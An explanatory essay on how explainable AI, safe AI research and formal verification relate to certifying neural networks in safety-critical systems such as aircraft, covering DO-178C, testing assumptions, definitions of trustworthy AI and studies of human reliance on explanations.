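# Explainable AI, Safe AI and the Certification of Complex Systems

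## What explainable AI, safe AI and certification are

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show people why a machine-learned model gave a particular output, or how the model works in general. Safe AI is research on keeping such models from causing harm. Certification, which is older than either, is an independent body's confirmation that a product or process meets set requirements. Regulators and customers rely on that confirmation. A neural network is a model whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions, and all three matter when an engineer wants to put one into an aircraft, a car or a factory machine.

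Engineers can inspect ordinary safety-critical software line by line against its requirements and sometimes prove properties of it. With a neural network, they have a long list of numerical weights instead, and the question is whether an explanation of the network can serve the same purpose as inspection and proof. In 2016, a verification engineer suggested on the blog of Foretellix, a company that makes verification tools for automated vehicles, that explanations might serve as a "partial replacement for the (missing) source code". Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compare explanation to structural inspection and consider it a pathway to formal certification. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) asked 15 specialists in XAI and certification, who mostly expected explanations to be only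 a helpful addition. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing how systems with no learned parts are certified.

### How engineers certify a conventional system

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, use a standard definition of certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. The requirements come largely from technical standards. IEC 61508, first released around 1998, covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems with a safety function. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C covers airborne software. Laws rely on these standards, although the standards are not themselves laws. For instance, the European Union's Machinery Directive sets minimum safety and health requirements for machines, and harmonised standards provide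 the details. For a machine whose electronics perform a safety function, those details usually come from IEC 61508 or a related standard.

The work starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list the situations in which the system could injure or kill someone, then rank them by danger in a risk assessment. The standards treat random and systematic faults differently. Random faults are physical, such as a relay that sticks or a memory cell that fails. Engineers can estimate how often these occur, and the standards set a maximum permissible probability of failure. Systematic faults are mistakes in the specification or design, present in every copy of the product from the first day. The standards address them by prescribing working methods, with more methods for more dangerous situations. Software does not wear out, so its own faults are systematic, and most of the remaining process exists to catch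 them.

Aviation provides a full example of this process. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers start with the functions of the whole aircraft and assign them to systems, then subsystems, and finally individual items of software or hardware. They then refine the requirements for each software item. High-level requirements specify how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them, as a practitioner explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*.

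In an invented example, the high-level requirement for a landing-gear warning is that an alarm sounds when the aircraft is below 800 feet and the gear is not locked down. The low-level requirements specify the sensor inputs, the units and the comparison. The code is a few lines, with a single "if" that joins two conditions.

DO-178C requires engineers to record the links between requirements and code in both directions, a practice known as traceability. Engineers can follow the links from requirements to code to check whether programmers implemented every requirement, and from code to requirements to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement and may do things nobody intended. Test engineers at NASA can also trace a failed test back to an incomplete or unclear requirement.

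Verification then checks the code against its requirements through review, analysis and test. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more thorough the tests must be. At the lower levels they must run every statement, then every branch. The most demanding criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own. The gear alarm needs three tests. It must sound when the aircraft is low with the gear up, and stay silent when the aircraft is high with the gear up or low with the gear down. An inspector who has seen the three results and the few lines of code has good reason to trust the alarm at 350 feet, although no test used that altitude.

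At the end, someone outside the project examines the record, much of which DO-178C requires. The standard consists of objectives for each process in the software's life, activities that satisfy those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Two of the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard, but assume that the evidence is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a test log but less obviously so for a machine-generated explanation, which can be wrong without anyone meaning to mislead.

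Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, estimates that the previous edition, DO-178B, was the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades. It was never compulsory. The US regulator, the FAA, treats the current standard as one acceptable means of compliance among possible others in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), so a manufacturer with a neural network is free to propose a different argument. Holloway set out to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, leading from the evidence to the conclusion that the software is fit to fly. In some other industries, engineers write such an argument for each product and call it a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

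### What makes a passed test informative

Nobody can test every altitude, let alone every combination of inputs to a flight computer. Drawing a conclusion about all inputs from a finite number of passed tests therefore requires assumptions. Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, provided someone can show that the tests are reliable, which is the difficult part.

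Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, wrote the gap down as a formula. A tester who checks a property P on the inputs t₁ to tₙ, and concludes that the program is correct, has assumed at least this:

P(t₁) ∧ P(t₂) ∧ … ∧ P(tₙ) ⟹ P(x) for every x

The stronger a tester's assumptions about a program, the fewer tests they need to run. A tester who assumes almost nothing has to run every possible test, usually an infinite number, while one who assumes that the program is correct need not run any. Practical testing falls between these extremes, and if an incorrect program passes, it must have violated one of the assumptions.

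Much depends on the uniformity hypothesis, that if the property holds for one value in a class of similar inputs, it holds for all of them. Bernot and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, and observe that testers often make it without stating it. How believable it is depends on how the tester chooses the classes, so they derived the classes from the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. For example, a function that checks whether a list of numbers is in order can be defined as comparing the first two numbers and then checking the rest of the list. This definition gives four cases, according to whether the first pair is in order and whether the rest is, and one test can represent each case.

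In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) describe the competent programmer hypothesis, which is roughly that a programmer who understands the task writes either a correct program or one close to a correct program. Testing then only has to rule out incorrect programs that are close to correct. Mutation testing relies on this idea. The tester makes many small changes to the program and looks for inputs that distinguish the original from every altered version that behaves differently. Budd and colleagues also studied the coupling effect, in which test data that exposes the smallest alterations also exposes larger ones. They proved that it holds for programs written as decision tables, under some restrictions on the tables. For a table with n yes-or-no conditions and m rules, at most 2nm tests are enough, even though there may be 2ⁿ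 different inputs.

One of the certification experts told Fresz and colleagues that both hypotheses are hard to justify for a neural network. Testers of the list-checking function could derive four classes from the four cases in its definition, but a network that finds runways in camera images has no such definition. A tester can group the images by weather and time of day, but the network's behaviour may not follow the same grouping. It may not even be uniform among near-identical images. Changes too small for the human eye to notice can make a network give a wrong answer, and *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists this weakness among the basic obstacles to relying on such models.

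A neural network has no competent programmer in the relevant sense. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure, but an optimisation algorithm sets the weights, so the resulting errors may not resemble human slips such as a wrong sign or a forgotten case. Engineers can add a failed case to the training data and retrain the network, but the Foretellix post points out that only a lot of further testing can show whether this removed the whole fault or just one instance of it.

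Difficulties arise well before testing. Vidot and colleagues note that no text can define every way a runway may look in every light and weather, so developers would collect millions of images and hope that these supply what the written requirement leaves out. They then have to describe the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and show that the images represent it. Traceability also fails, because individual weights don't correspond to requirements and nobody can justify them one at a time. However, an analysis of automotive standards by Salay and co-authors, cited by Mohseni and colleagues, found that most software safety methods still applied to machine-learned models, although about 40% did not.

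### Explainable AI and its methods

Programs that explain their conclusions existed long before today's neural networks. In the 1970s, developers built expert systems that reasoned with hand-written if-then rules, and some of these systems could explain their reasoning. A doctor using MYCIN, a Stanford system for diagnosing bacterial infections, could ask for the reason behind a question or a conclusion, and the program would display the rules involved. Such an explanation could hardly be wrong about the program's reasoning, because it showed the same rules the program used to reason.

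Learned models have no rules to display. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, planned to run for about five years. Its goal was learning systems that could "explain their rationale, characterize their strengths and weaknesses" and convey how they would behave in future. DARPA wanted to help soldiers judge when to trust a machine, and gave little attention to certification. LIME appeared in the same year and SHAP in the next, and they remain among the most common methods. Both score inputs by how much they contribute to an output. For an image, the scores produce a heatmap, which can show that a region mattered but not whether its shape or its texture was responsible. Partly for this reason, researchers began in about 2018 to explain models using human concepts such as "striped". Researchers in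 mechanistic interpretability start from a network's exact computations and try to state the procedure it has learned.

Explanations can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. They can also be post-hoc, coming from a separate method applied to a finished model, or built-in, coming from a model whose structure people can read.

| Family | Scope | Origin | What it gives |
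|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients) | Mostly local | Post-hoc | A score for each input feature's contribution to one output |
| Counterfactual explanation | Local | Post-hoc | A change to the input that would have led to a different output, such as a higher income on a refused loan application |
| Example-based explanation | Mostly local | Post-hoc | Cases from the data that resemble the input in question |
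| Concept-based explanation | Local or global | Mostly post-hoc | An account of the decision in terms that people already use |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Local or global | Post-hoc | A description of the internal features and circuits behind a behaviour |
| Interpretable ("white-box") model | Both | Built-in | A model short or simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree or an equation with few terms |
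| Neuro-symbolic model | Both, for the reasoning part | Built-in | Explicit reasoning steps on top of a network that handles perception |

People also want explanations for different purposes, so a display that reassures a pilot may be useless to an approving authority. Vidot and colleagues identify four audiences in aviation: the designer who debugs the system, the authority that approves it, the pilot who must decide whether to act on its output, and the investigator who examines an incident.

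Post-hoc methods are convenient, but they can describe the model inaccurately. The Foretellix post describes an early case from image recognition, in which researchers extended a classifier of wild birds with a system that wrote sentences about wingspan, beak and belly. According to the post, that system had apparently learned its sentences from human descriptions. If so, the classifier might have recognised an albatross by the water beneath it while the text mentioned the hooked yellow beak. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Here it would be low, however sensible the sentence sounded. The post suggests that even these "pseudo-explanations" could help a verification engineer with debugging and with measuring what the tests had covered, which is a more modest use than replacing an inspection.

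### Safe AI research

Safe AI research deals with models that do well in the laboratory but fail outside it. Mohseni and colleagues, who reviewed about 300 papers, treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its hazards and fallbacks, and describe a single model only as more or less dependable. A car can be unsafe even if its model is dependable, and a mediocre model may be tolerable in a machine that stops whenever its model's output is uncertain.

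The field has several strands. Robustness research tries to keep a model's error low when its inputs vary. The quantity that matters is the true error of a model h,

R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y],

the probability that its output for an input x differs from the correct answer y when the pairs (x, y) come from the conditions of use. Nobody can compute this, so developers estimate it by the share of mistakes on test data that they kept out of training. The estimate stands only as long as real inputs resemble the test data. Mohseni and colleagues therefore separate the ordinary error on familiar data from the extra error when conditions shift, for instance in unfamiliar weather, and from the error that an attacker provokes with a crafted input.

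Verification research aims to prove that a network has a stated property, but large networks require so much computation that this is difficult. Research on uncertainty estimation aims to measure how far each output can be relied on. A network's own probability scores are a poor substitute because the network can give a wrong answer a high score. Monitoring research builds on uncertainty estimates. A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and triggers a fallback when something is wrong, for example when an input looks unlike anything in the training data. Conventional systems also have monitors, but these use fixed rules to detect software crashes and hardware errors, so they would not detect a network mistaking a taxiway for a runway.

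Traceability connects safe AI to explainable AI. Engineering standards expect an assessor to be able to trace a design requirement to its implementation and back, and interpretability is the closest equivalent for a neural network. In an example Mohseni and colleagues mention, Bojarski and co-authors used a visualisation method to show that a network for steering a car had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. This is useful to an assessor, but it falls short of a trace because it does not show what else the network responds to. Mohseni and colleagues report that nobody has shown interpretability methods to be complete enough for this purpose, and that in practice designers use them to improve networks and rarely to support a safety assessment. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020. They count explainability among the pillars of certification,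 along with robustness, uncertainty and verification, and found that researchers mostly studied each pillar separately.

### Testing, proof, assurance and the two meanings of "certified"

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and examining the results. For a learned model, the result is usually an error rate, which describes average performance and does not guarantee correct output for any single input. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof can be conclusive, but only for that property and that set, and someone has to write the property down first. Engineers who say "verification" without the adjective normally include reviews and tests. Assurance is a broader term for confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. The evidence can include tests, proofs and records of how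 the developers worked.

An independent body grants certification based on such evidence, so developers cannot certify a system by supplying a proof themselves, however careful they are. Certification does not require proof, and airliners carry a lot of certified software that nobody has formally verified.

Certification is easily confused with "certified robustness", a term machine learning researchers use for a mathematical guarantee about one model. The guarantee is typically that no change to a given input below a stated size will alter the output, and it doesn't require an outside body. A runway detector could have this guarantee for every image in its test set and still be unfit for an aircraft, if the guarantee covers faint changes to pixels but not the effects of fog.

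Writers on certifying learned systems give roughly four answers to what certification should be based on. Some want formal proof, arguing that neither tests nor explanations cover untried inputs. Vinuesa and colleagues would combine performance tests with an understanding of what the model has learned, and move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". Most of the experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues think explanations help developers find faults but give certifiers little to rely on. Others would accept measured reliability, with runtime monitors to catch the remaining failures, and would not require an explanation before approval.

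## What it means for an AI system to be trustworthy

Trust is an attitude someone takes towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that would justify that attitude. When Vinuesa and colleagues call for a move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", they are describing the attitude of people who rely on a model, and those people can be wrong. A pilot may trust a runway detector that often misses runways and distrust one that has never missed any. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues also distinguish both trust and trustworthiness from trusting behaviour. A pilot who doubts a warning may still obey it because the airline's procedures require it. A certifier examines the system and its maker, and so needs an account of trustworthiness.

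### Trust between people and trust in machines

Most philosophical work on trust is about people. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. She argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will and accepting that they could do harm.

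In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argues that one person trusts another in some matter when she thinks he has reasons of his own to take her interests seriously, often because he wants their dealings to continue. A shopkeeper who depends on repeat customers can be trustworthy in this sense without feeling any affection for them.

Onora O'Neill, whose 2002 Reith Lectures *A Question of Trust* dealt with public institutions, has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. She names competence, honesty and reliability as the qualities to look for. Researchers who study trust in AI have a similar aim, calibration, which means matching users' trust to what a system can do. According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), this reduces the risk of both overtrust and mistrust.

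A neural network can be competent and reliable, but it has no good will or desire for repeat business, although the company that makes it may have both. Honesty is a quality of the people who report the network's test results.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a definition intended for machines. It starts from risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score may lose money if the score is wrong, and without some such risk there is no trust to discuss. The officer must also trust the model to do something in particular, which they call a contract. High accuracy could be the contract, or equal performance for people of different races, and it always applies in a context. They then define the two terms separately:

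- A model M is trustworthy to a contract C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- A person trusts M to maintain C if she perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.

Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's ability would change the trust. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional. A well-funded developer may produce both good screens and a good model, in which case her trust will do no harm. But she would trust a worse model with the same screens just as much, so her trust is unwarranted. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again.

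Explanations are one possible cause of warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from seeing how the model reasons. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning and that reasoning to match what she already considers good reasoning. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for an expert task and still gain no intrinsic trust, because she doesn't know which branches an expert would accept.

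Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, and Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation. It depends on whether the test data represent the conditions of use, whether those conditions stay roughly the same, and whether a good score implies that the model can keep the contract. People can also gain extrinsic trust by proxy, through the opinion of an expert who need not face the risk herself. Certification plays this role for airline passengers, who never see the tests.

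An explanation can also change what a model can be used for. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time. If it scores loan applicants, and an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group and usually wrong about another, a loan officer can use it for the first group. Its overall accuracy is still 50%, but the officer now knows which outputs are likely to be correct. In a landing system, this would help only if something else could handle the cases where the model is usually wrong.

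Ferrario and Loi (2022) connect explanation to trust through monitoring. They treat trust as "anti-monitoring", roughly a readiness to rely on something without checking it. They then link the justification for calling an AI trustworthy to the need to monitor it in use. On this account, an engineer who adds a runtime monitor trusts the AI less, although the system as a whole may deserve more trust.

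### The European and American lists

Public bodies have mostly defined trustworthy AI by listing properties. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), prepared by the advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in 2023 and is now revising. The table pairs the European requirements with the nearest characteristics in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), and the last column gives examples of what an assessor might measure or check.

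| European requirement | Nearest NIST characteristic | What an assessor might measure or check |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate entry | Whether an operator can intervene, and how fast |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Error rates, failures over time, resistance to attack |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Success of attempts to recover personal data |
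| Transparency, including explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Whether documents exist; how well users can predict outputs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Differences in error rates between groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry | Energy use; wider social effects only roughly |
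| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Whether audit records and a route to redress exist |

The European list has one entry for safety and robustness, which also covers accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan. NIST lists safety separately and uses the definition in an international standard, which says that a system should not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. In the European list, explainability is part of transparency, and explanations should suit whoever needs them. NIST gives explainability and interpretability their own joint entry. It associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how the system reached a decision, and interpretability with why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base of its list and a necessary condition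 of trustworthiness, but doesn't give explainability that status.

Error rates are the easiest items to measure. Safety is harder to measure because an assessor first needs the defined conditions and a list of hazards. Fairness has several formal measures, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that no solution can satisfy all of them.

Explainability is even harder to measure. When Jacovi and colleagues matched the European requirements to existing tools, they found several for technical explainability, including methods that produce heatmaps. But producing a heatmap does not measure how explainable the model is. They listed no explanatory method for "fallback plan and general safety".

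In *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, NIST asks organisations to document any risks or characteristics they will not or cannot measure. The European group turned its requirements into a checklist in July 2020 so that developers and deployers could assess themselves. A company can complete either exercise without outside confirmation of the result, so neither is certification.

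### "Safe" and "trustworthy" as synonyms

Writers on certification often treat "safe" and "trustworthy" as equivalent. In the abstract of their interview study, Fresz and colleagues refer to "safe—or so-called trustworthy—AI". The German Aerospace Center's page on safety certification, *Safe and standard-compliant AI*, gives explainability, interpretability, fairness and transparency as examples of what trustworthy AI must have. CERTAIN, a European research network for trustworthy AI, describes research on the subject as heterogeneous, with objectives that are often unclear.

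When people use "trustworthy" to mean "safe", they can easily make a mistaken inference. They see explainability listed among the qualities that make AI trustworthy and conclude that an explainable system must be safer. Two hypothetical machines show why this doesn't follow.

A robot arm sorts metal parts inside a strong fence. A large neural network chooses which part to pick up, and nobody can explain its choices. A conventional interlock cuts the power whenever someone opens the gate, so the arm may sort badly, but it endangers no one under the conditions its makers defined. By contrast, an automatic car brake follows a single readable rule, to brake for any object ahead that is more than one metre tall. Anyone can explain all its decisions, but it will not brake for a toddler who is shorter than that.

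The robot is a convenient case because the fence and interlock provide all of the safety. Engineers can't put a fence around a runway detector, so they need evidence about the network itself, and explainability is more relevant there. Anyone who read the braking rule, for example, would notice the fault. NIST similarly warns that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate or secure, but adds that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is. Explainability can therefore help people find out whether a system is safe, even though it isn't part of the definition of safety.

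### Objections to the term

Some philosophers deny that a machine can be trustworthy, however well it performs. Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI has no emotions and cannot be held responsible for its actions, so it does not meet accounts of trust based on good will or obligation. It can meet an account based on predicted performance, but Ryan considers that reliance rather than trust. He also worries that calling machines trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use them.

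Jacovi and colleagues could accept much of this. They acknowledge that their notion of trustworthiness differs from the one in sociology, and that trust in automation can count as reliance if users don't attribute intentions to the automation. They favour the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. A certifier would lose little by calling a network "reliable for this use" and reserving "trustworthy" for the company. Whether reliability alone justifies using the network is a separate dispute.

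Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European expert group, objected to the term "trustworthy AI" for political reasons. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an April 2019 newspaper article, he called it a marketing narrative invented by industry. He complained that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and that the final guidelines no longer contained "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

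The requirements can be sound regardless of where the term came from, and *Keep Trusting* describes the guidelines as a forerunner of and inspiration for the proposed EU AI Act. Metzinger's complaint is more convincing for self-assessment, since a company could complete the checklist and advertise the result. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that stating where a system falls short can help with warranted concerns about ethics washing. An independent certifier who can refuse approval would help more, as long as the requirements are specific enough for a product to fail them.

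Neither list gives a rule for trading one property against another. Suppose model A makes errors on 0.5% of inputs and nobody can explain it, while model B makes errors on 2% and anyone can understand it. Neither is better overall until someone decides how much the extra 1.5 percentage points of error matter relative to explainability. NIST acknowledges that an analysis can reveal that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that the choice depends on the values at stake in the context.

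NIST also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which suggests that a high score on one shouldn't make up for a low score on another. A certifier could apply this by setting minimums. If errors are acceptable on at most 1% of inputs, model B fails, however readable it is. If the limit is 3%, both models pass, and the certifier may prefer B for its readability. Someone still has to choose the limit and decide whether explainability should have its own minimum.

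### Experiments on explanations and reliance

Developers often justify explanations by claiming that they help people decide when to follow a model's advice. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

In early experiments, people made better decisions with an explained recommendation than on their own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model would have done better still without the people. For example, in a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. Because the model was so much more accurate than people, anything that made them defer to it more often would have raised their scores.

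Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that LIME identified as influential or phrases that an expert chose. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the model because it was right 84% of the time.

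On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. They scored 89% when shown the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation of the answer, which was not significantly different from 89% (p = 0.24). Explanations did not significantly improve scores over confidence on the other tasks either.

The averages combine opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce blind agreement with the model by also showing the case for its second most likely answer whenever its confidence was low. Participants then agreed less often with uncertain advice, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, even with expert-written explanations. Even so,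 70% of those who saw the expert-written version in the beer task rated the model's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

More recent work has found a small benefit from explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice that combined several types of input into one recommendation with advice split by type of input, each with and without a written explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for split advice. Splitting the advice measurably reduced people's correction of wrong advice, but adding explanations did not. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), and the paper cautions that the gain is not evidence that people could tell the two apart. If the advice was right more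 often than wrong, people could produce such a gain just by following all advice slightly more often.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that written explanations supporting a model's answer cause over-reliance, because users tend to believe plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. It proposes giving these explanations only when a user's trust is low, when the user is more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

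Self-reported reliance is a weak guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it correlated only moderately with following the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who reported more reliance also used explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported less reliance. These correlations don't show whether explanations increased reliance or people who already relied on the system turned to them. Some participants treated logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the decision was unreliable, which is how advocates hope people will use explanations.

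None of this applies directly to a certifier, who can spend weeks on one model and consult specialists, while a crowd worker judging a beer review decides in seconds and risks only a small bonus. But expertise does not fully protect against unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and co-authors in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, were prone to it.

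### What a certifier could attest

If trustworthiness requires good will, no certifier can attest that a neural network is trustworthy. A certifier can attest to something close to trustworthiness in the manufacturer, for example that its engineers are competent and that its records include failed tests as well as passed ones. Conventional certification already examines such records.

In the contractual sense of trustworthiness, a certifier can attest that a system meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. In a hypothetical case, she might attest that a detector finds at least 99.9% of runways in daylight at listed airports, with whatever statistical confidence the tests support. This would not cover night landings. She also could not certify the detector as trustworthy in general, because there would be no contract to check it against.

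A certifier working from a list of properties can report on each one separately. Some entries would be measurements, such as error rates, and others would record only that a document or procedure exists. If nobody has found a way to measure a property, she would have to note that on the certificate. To combine the entries into one verdict, she would need minimums or weights, which neither the European nor the American list contains.

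If "trustworthy" means "safe", a certifier can attest that the risk from the identified hazards is acceptable within the operational design domain. Her evidence might include a faithful explanation, but not the mere fact that the system has an explanation feature. The certificate would not cover fairness or privacy.

Some developers call a system "trustworthy" if people actually trust it. Under that definition, a certifier could report the results of a trial, such as how often pilots followed correct warnings and overrode false ones. A survey in which pilots called the explanations helpful would not measure either of these.

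## The view that certification needs formal proof

A certifier who attests that a detector finds at least 99.9% of runways is generalising from a sample. Some researchers think a sample is too weak a basis for approving a function whose failure could kill people. They want formal verification, because a proof also covers untested inputs. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang call provable guarantees essential for critical decisions that a system makes on its own. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) say such guarantees are also essential for certification.

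### The argument from untried inputs

A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. Ten million test images would cover almost none of them. Testers also cannot safely assume, as they often do with ordinary software, that a network treats similar inputs alike. In one example that Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce, changing a single pixel of a dashboard-camera image to green made a network classify a red traffic light as green.

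Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to systems that keep aircraft from colliding in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. One wrong instruction could send a pilot towards another aircraft, and they argue that no finite test set can certify correct output for every possible input.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the kind of verification tool that would replace the test set. It takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, all in mathematical form. It then checks whether the system satisfies the property in that environment, and usually produces a counterexample if it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the property might be that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Chip designers already use such tools routinely.

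So does the aviation industry. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 opened the way to certification by formal methods in the 2010s. They describe how engineers combine several tools on conventional avionics code:

- With Frama-C, engineers write down what a single function in the C language must do and prove that it does so. An automatic solver completes about 95% of the proof steps.
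- Astrée analyses whole C programs of up to a few million lines for errors such as arithmetic overflow.
- CompCert translates C into machine code, and comes with a proof that the translation adds no errors.

The tools depend on one another. The Frama-C proofs assume that the program has no invalid memory accesses, and engineers check this assumption with Astrée. CompCert then ensures that whatever they prove about the C code also holds for the machine code in the aircraft.

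This precedent shows that certifiers accept proof in place of some tests, but not that they require it. The case for requiring proof is stronger for neural networks, because they lack the readable code, traceable requirements and competent programmer that certifiers can rely on for conventional software.

### How a verifier works

Let f be the network, X the set of inputs to cover and S the set of safe outputs. The verifier has to establish that

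for all x in X, f(x) lies in S.

For a collision-avoidance network, X might contain every situation with another aircraft close ahead, and S might contain every output except "clear of conflict". For an image classifier, X often contains every image that differs from a given photograph by less than a set amount at each pixel, and S contains the outputs that give the correct label. Machine learning researchers call the second property local robustness, or certified robustness when it has been proved.

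Most of the networks in this research are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But a large network is hard to analyse because its units have an enormous number of combinations of states.

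A verification method is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only when there is one. Certification needs soundness, because an unsound method could "prove" that a dangerous system is safe. Incompleteness is less serious, since at worst a safe network goes without a proof. Urban and Miné point out that no fully automatic tool can decide correctness for every program. Complete methods do exist for simple ReLU networks, which have no loops, but they can take a very long time to run.

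The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its three inputs each lie between 0 and 1.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃)

y = h₁ + h₂ + 0.2h₃

Suppose the output y is unsafe above 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, works forward through the network and records the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂ and h₃. Adding the highest values gives y ≤ 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. This bound is sound but exceeds 1.5, so the method returns "unknown".

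The bound is loose because it allows h₁ and h₂ to reach 1 together, which is impossible. Case splitting removes the error by treating each sign of x₁ − x₂ separately:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.2x₃, which is at most 1.2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁ + 0.2x₃, which is also at most 1.2.

The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.2 and the network is safe. The bound is exact, because the input (1, 0, 1) produces 1.2.

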